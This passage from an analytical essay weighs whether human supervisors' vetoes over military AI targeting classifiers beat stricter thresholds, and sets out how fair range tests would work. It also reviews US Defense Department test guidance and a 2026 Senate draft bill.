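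This is possible because the supervisor can act only on flags. At 99.5% specificity, the classifier correctly clears about 945 objects. If the supervisor could also turn all-clears into attacks, and wrongly did so for 1% of these objects, they would cause about nine wrong attacks, far more than the two they prevent.

However, an army can also reduce wrong attacks by making the classifier stricter. These estimates assume that the classifier's scores for targets and for other objects follow bell curves of the same width. Starting from 95% specificity, the army could raise the threshold until the classifier alone missed 4.9 targets, as many as the army misses with the supervisor's veto. Wrong attacks would then fall to about 22, compared with 28.5 under the veto. Starting from 99.5% specificity, they would fall to about 1.6, compared with 2.85.

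The supervisor in this example is therefore less useful than a stricter threshold, despite catching 40% of the wrong flags. This result depends on the bell curves. If the classifier scores a decoy or an unfamiliar civilian truck as a certain target, no reasonable threshold will remove the flag, but a person who has spoken to the local unit might know that it isn't a target. The best argument for a veto is that supervisors have information the classifier lacks. An army could also raise the threshold and keep the supervisor.

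### When missed threats can kill

Vetoing a correct attack can also kill people. If a supervisor mistakes a missile for an airliner and vetoes the attack on it, the missile can destroy whatever it was aimed at. Comparing only wrong attacks would therefore unfairly favour the veto.

Whether the supervisor should have a veto depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed target. At 95% specificity, the supervisor prevents 19 wrong attacks and causes about 2.4 extra misses, so the veto does more good than harm unless a missed target is at least eight times as bad as a wrong attack. At 99.5%, the supervisor prevents only 1.9 wrong attacks for the same number of misses, so the veto is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least 1.25 times as bad as a missed target. At 99.95%, it must be 12.5 times as bad.

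In air defence, missing a threat may be much worse than attacking the wrong target. If a missed missile kills 20 people and a wrong attack kills an aircrew of two, the veto at 95% specificity saves 38 lives and loses about 48. With parked trucks, a wrong strike could easily be the worse error, because the army may find a missed truck again the next day, whereas a strike on the wrong one may kill a family. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as missing a truck, the veto is worth having even at 99.95% specificity. An army could therefore reasonably want a veto over its ground strikes but not over its missile defences.

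These thresholds hold only if the supervisor's alertness does not change as the classifier improves, which is doubtful. Half of all flags are wrong at 95% specificity, but only about one in 11 is wrong at 99.5%. A supervisor who has just approved ten correct flags in a row may be less likely to question the next one. If the share of wrong flags the supervisor stops falls from 40% to 20% and nothing else changes, a wrong attack has to be 2.5 times as bad as a missed target, rather than 1.25 times, before the veto is worthwhile.

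Some people would not weigh these deaths equally. If killing a bystander is worse than failing to prevent an enemy from killing someone, a wrong attack counts for more relative to a missed one, and the veto is more valuable. The legal duty to verify targets is another reason for the veto. But commanders would have to choose how much more weight to give a bystander's death and defend that ratio to the soldiers who depend on the weapon for protection.

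### What a fair test would need

An army could compare these arrangements on a training range without firing at anything. It knows what every vehicle there is, so the reference standard does not depend on the intelligence behind an attack. Researchers could record sensor data on the range and test analysts alone, the classifier alone and the two together on the same objects, as in a radiology reader study. They could then rerun the classifier at a stricter threshold, chosen so that it misses as many targets as the supervised system does, to see whether the supervisor adds anything that changing the threshold could not.

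Targets and wrong flags would have to be as rare in the test as in actual use. If researchers filled the test with wrong flags to save time, supervisors would soon learn to expect them. Keeping them rare makes the test larger, but still feasible. To measure a catch rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 90 wrong flags. In the example with 99.5% specificity, the classifier would have to scan about 19,000 objects to produce that many, but supervisors would review only the 1,000 or so that it flagged. Several supervisors could review the same flags. Analysts working without the classifier would have to examine all 19,000 objects, though researchers could divide the objects among them.

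The test would also need to give supervisors the same few seconds, competing tasks and radio traffic that they would have in a real unit, because supervising in a quiet room is a different job. No exercise can reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, so the results would probably overstate how well air defence supervisors in particular perform.

For each object, researchers should record the correct answer, the classifier's output and the person's final decision. They could then count correct and incorrect overrides separately, which accuracy scores and the switching rates in the aircraft experiments don't distinguish. It would also help to estimate how many people each mistaken attack would have killed, because supervisors may be better at stopping the deadliest ones.

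Finally, the test should include things that were not in the classifier's training data, such as new decoys, damaged vehicles or unfamiliar terrain. Researchers should report these results separately, because a combined average would depend on how many such cases they chose to include. Separate results would also let an army recalculate the average when it learned how often the enemy used decoys.

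### What American test guidance asks for

Some of this is already official policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must have a dataset that the developers have not seen, that represents the conditions of use and that includes examples unlike the training data. They must also evaluate the person and machine as a team, including whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual's measures include precision, the share of flags that are correct, which the published figures on Maven omit.

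The manual also provides for testing an AI model as a standalone component, so a test programme could cover the algorithm alone as well as the team. But its list of what to evaluate in human-machine integration omits the performance of people working without the software and the number of overrides. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it does not cover language models that might summarise intelligence for the officers choosing targets.

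The Department of Defense fills part of the gap in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems by recommending that testers compare systems with human performance baselines. The department concedes that current metrics do not account for people and machines working as partners, and recommends measures that take stress, workload and fatigue into account. It also recommends testing systems near the limits of their operating conditions and with invalid or unexpected inputs.

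Where a person must approve the system's recommendations, the guidebook suggests testing whether the interface lets that person make an informed decision. Where a person only monitors the system, it suggests testing whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. The second test could miss the most dangerous errors, because a classifier that confidently mistakes a bus for a missile launcher detects no anomaly and raises no alert. The supervisor then has to notice the mistake unprompted.

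The guidebook's advice on baselines and teams does not include running all three conditions on the same cases. The guidebook is not binding, and it excludes decision aids that do not physically act. This seems to exclude software that only recommends targets, even though a strike may depend on its recommendation. Such software fits better under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months earlier.

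According to the Arms Control Association, the draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June 2026 would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

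Those records could eventually supply the missing override counts if they also included what the supervisor decided and what the object turned out to be. Crews would probably be glad to report correct vetoes as near misses, but wrongful vetoes may be harder to find because the enemy vehicle drives away. The test office may also have less capacity to look for such cases, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.
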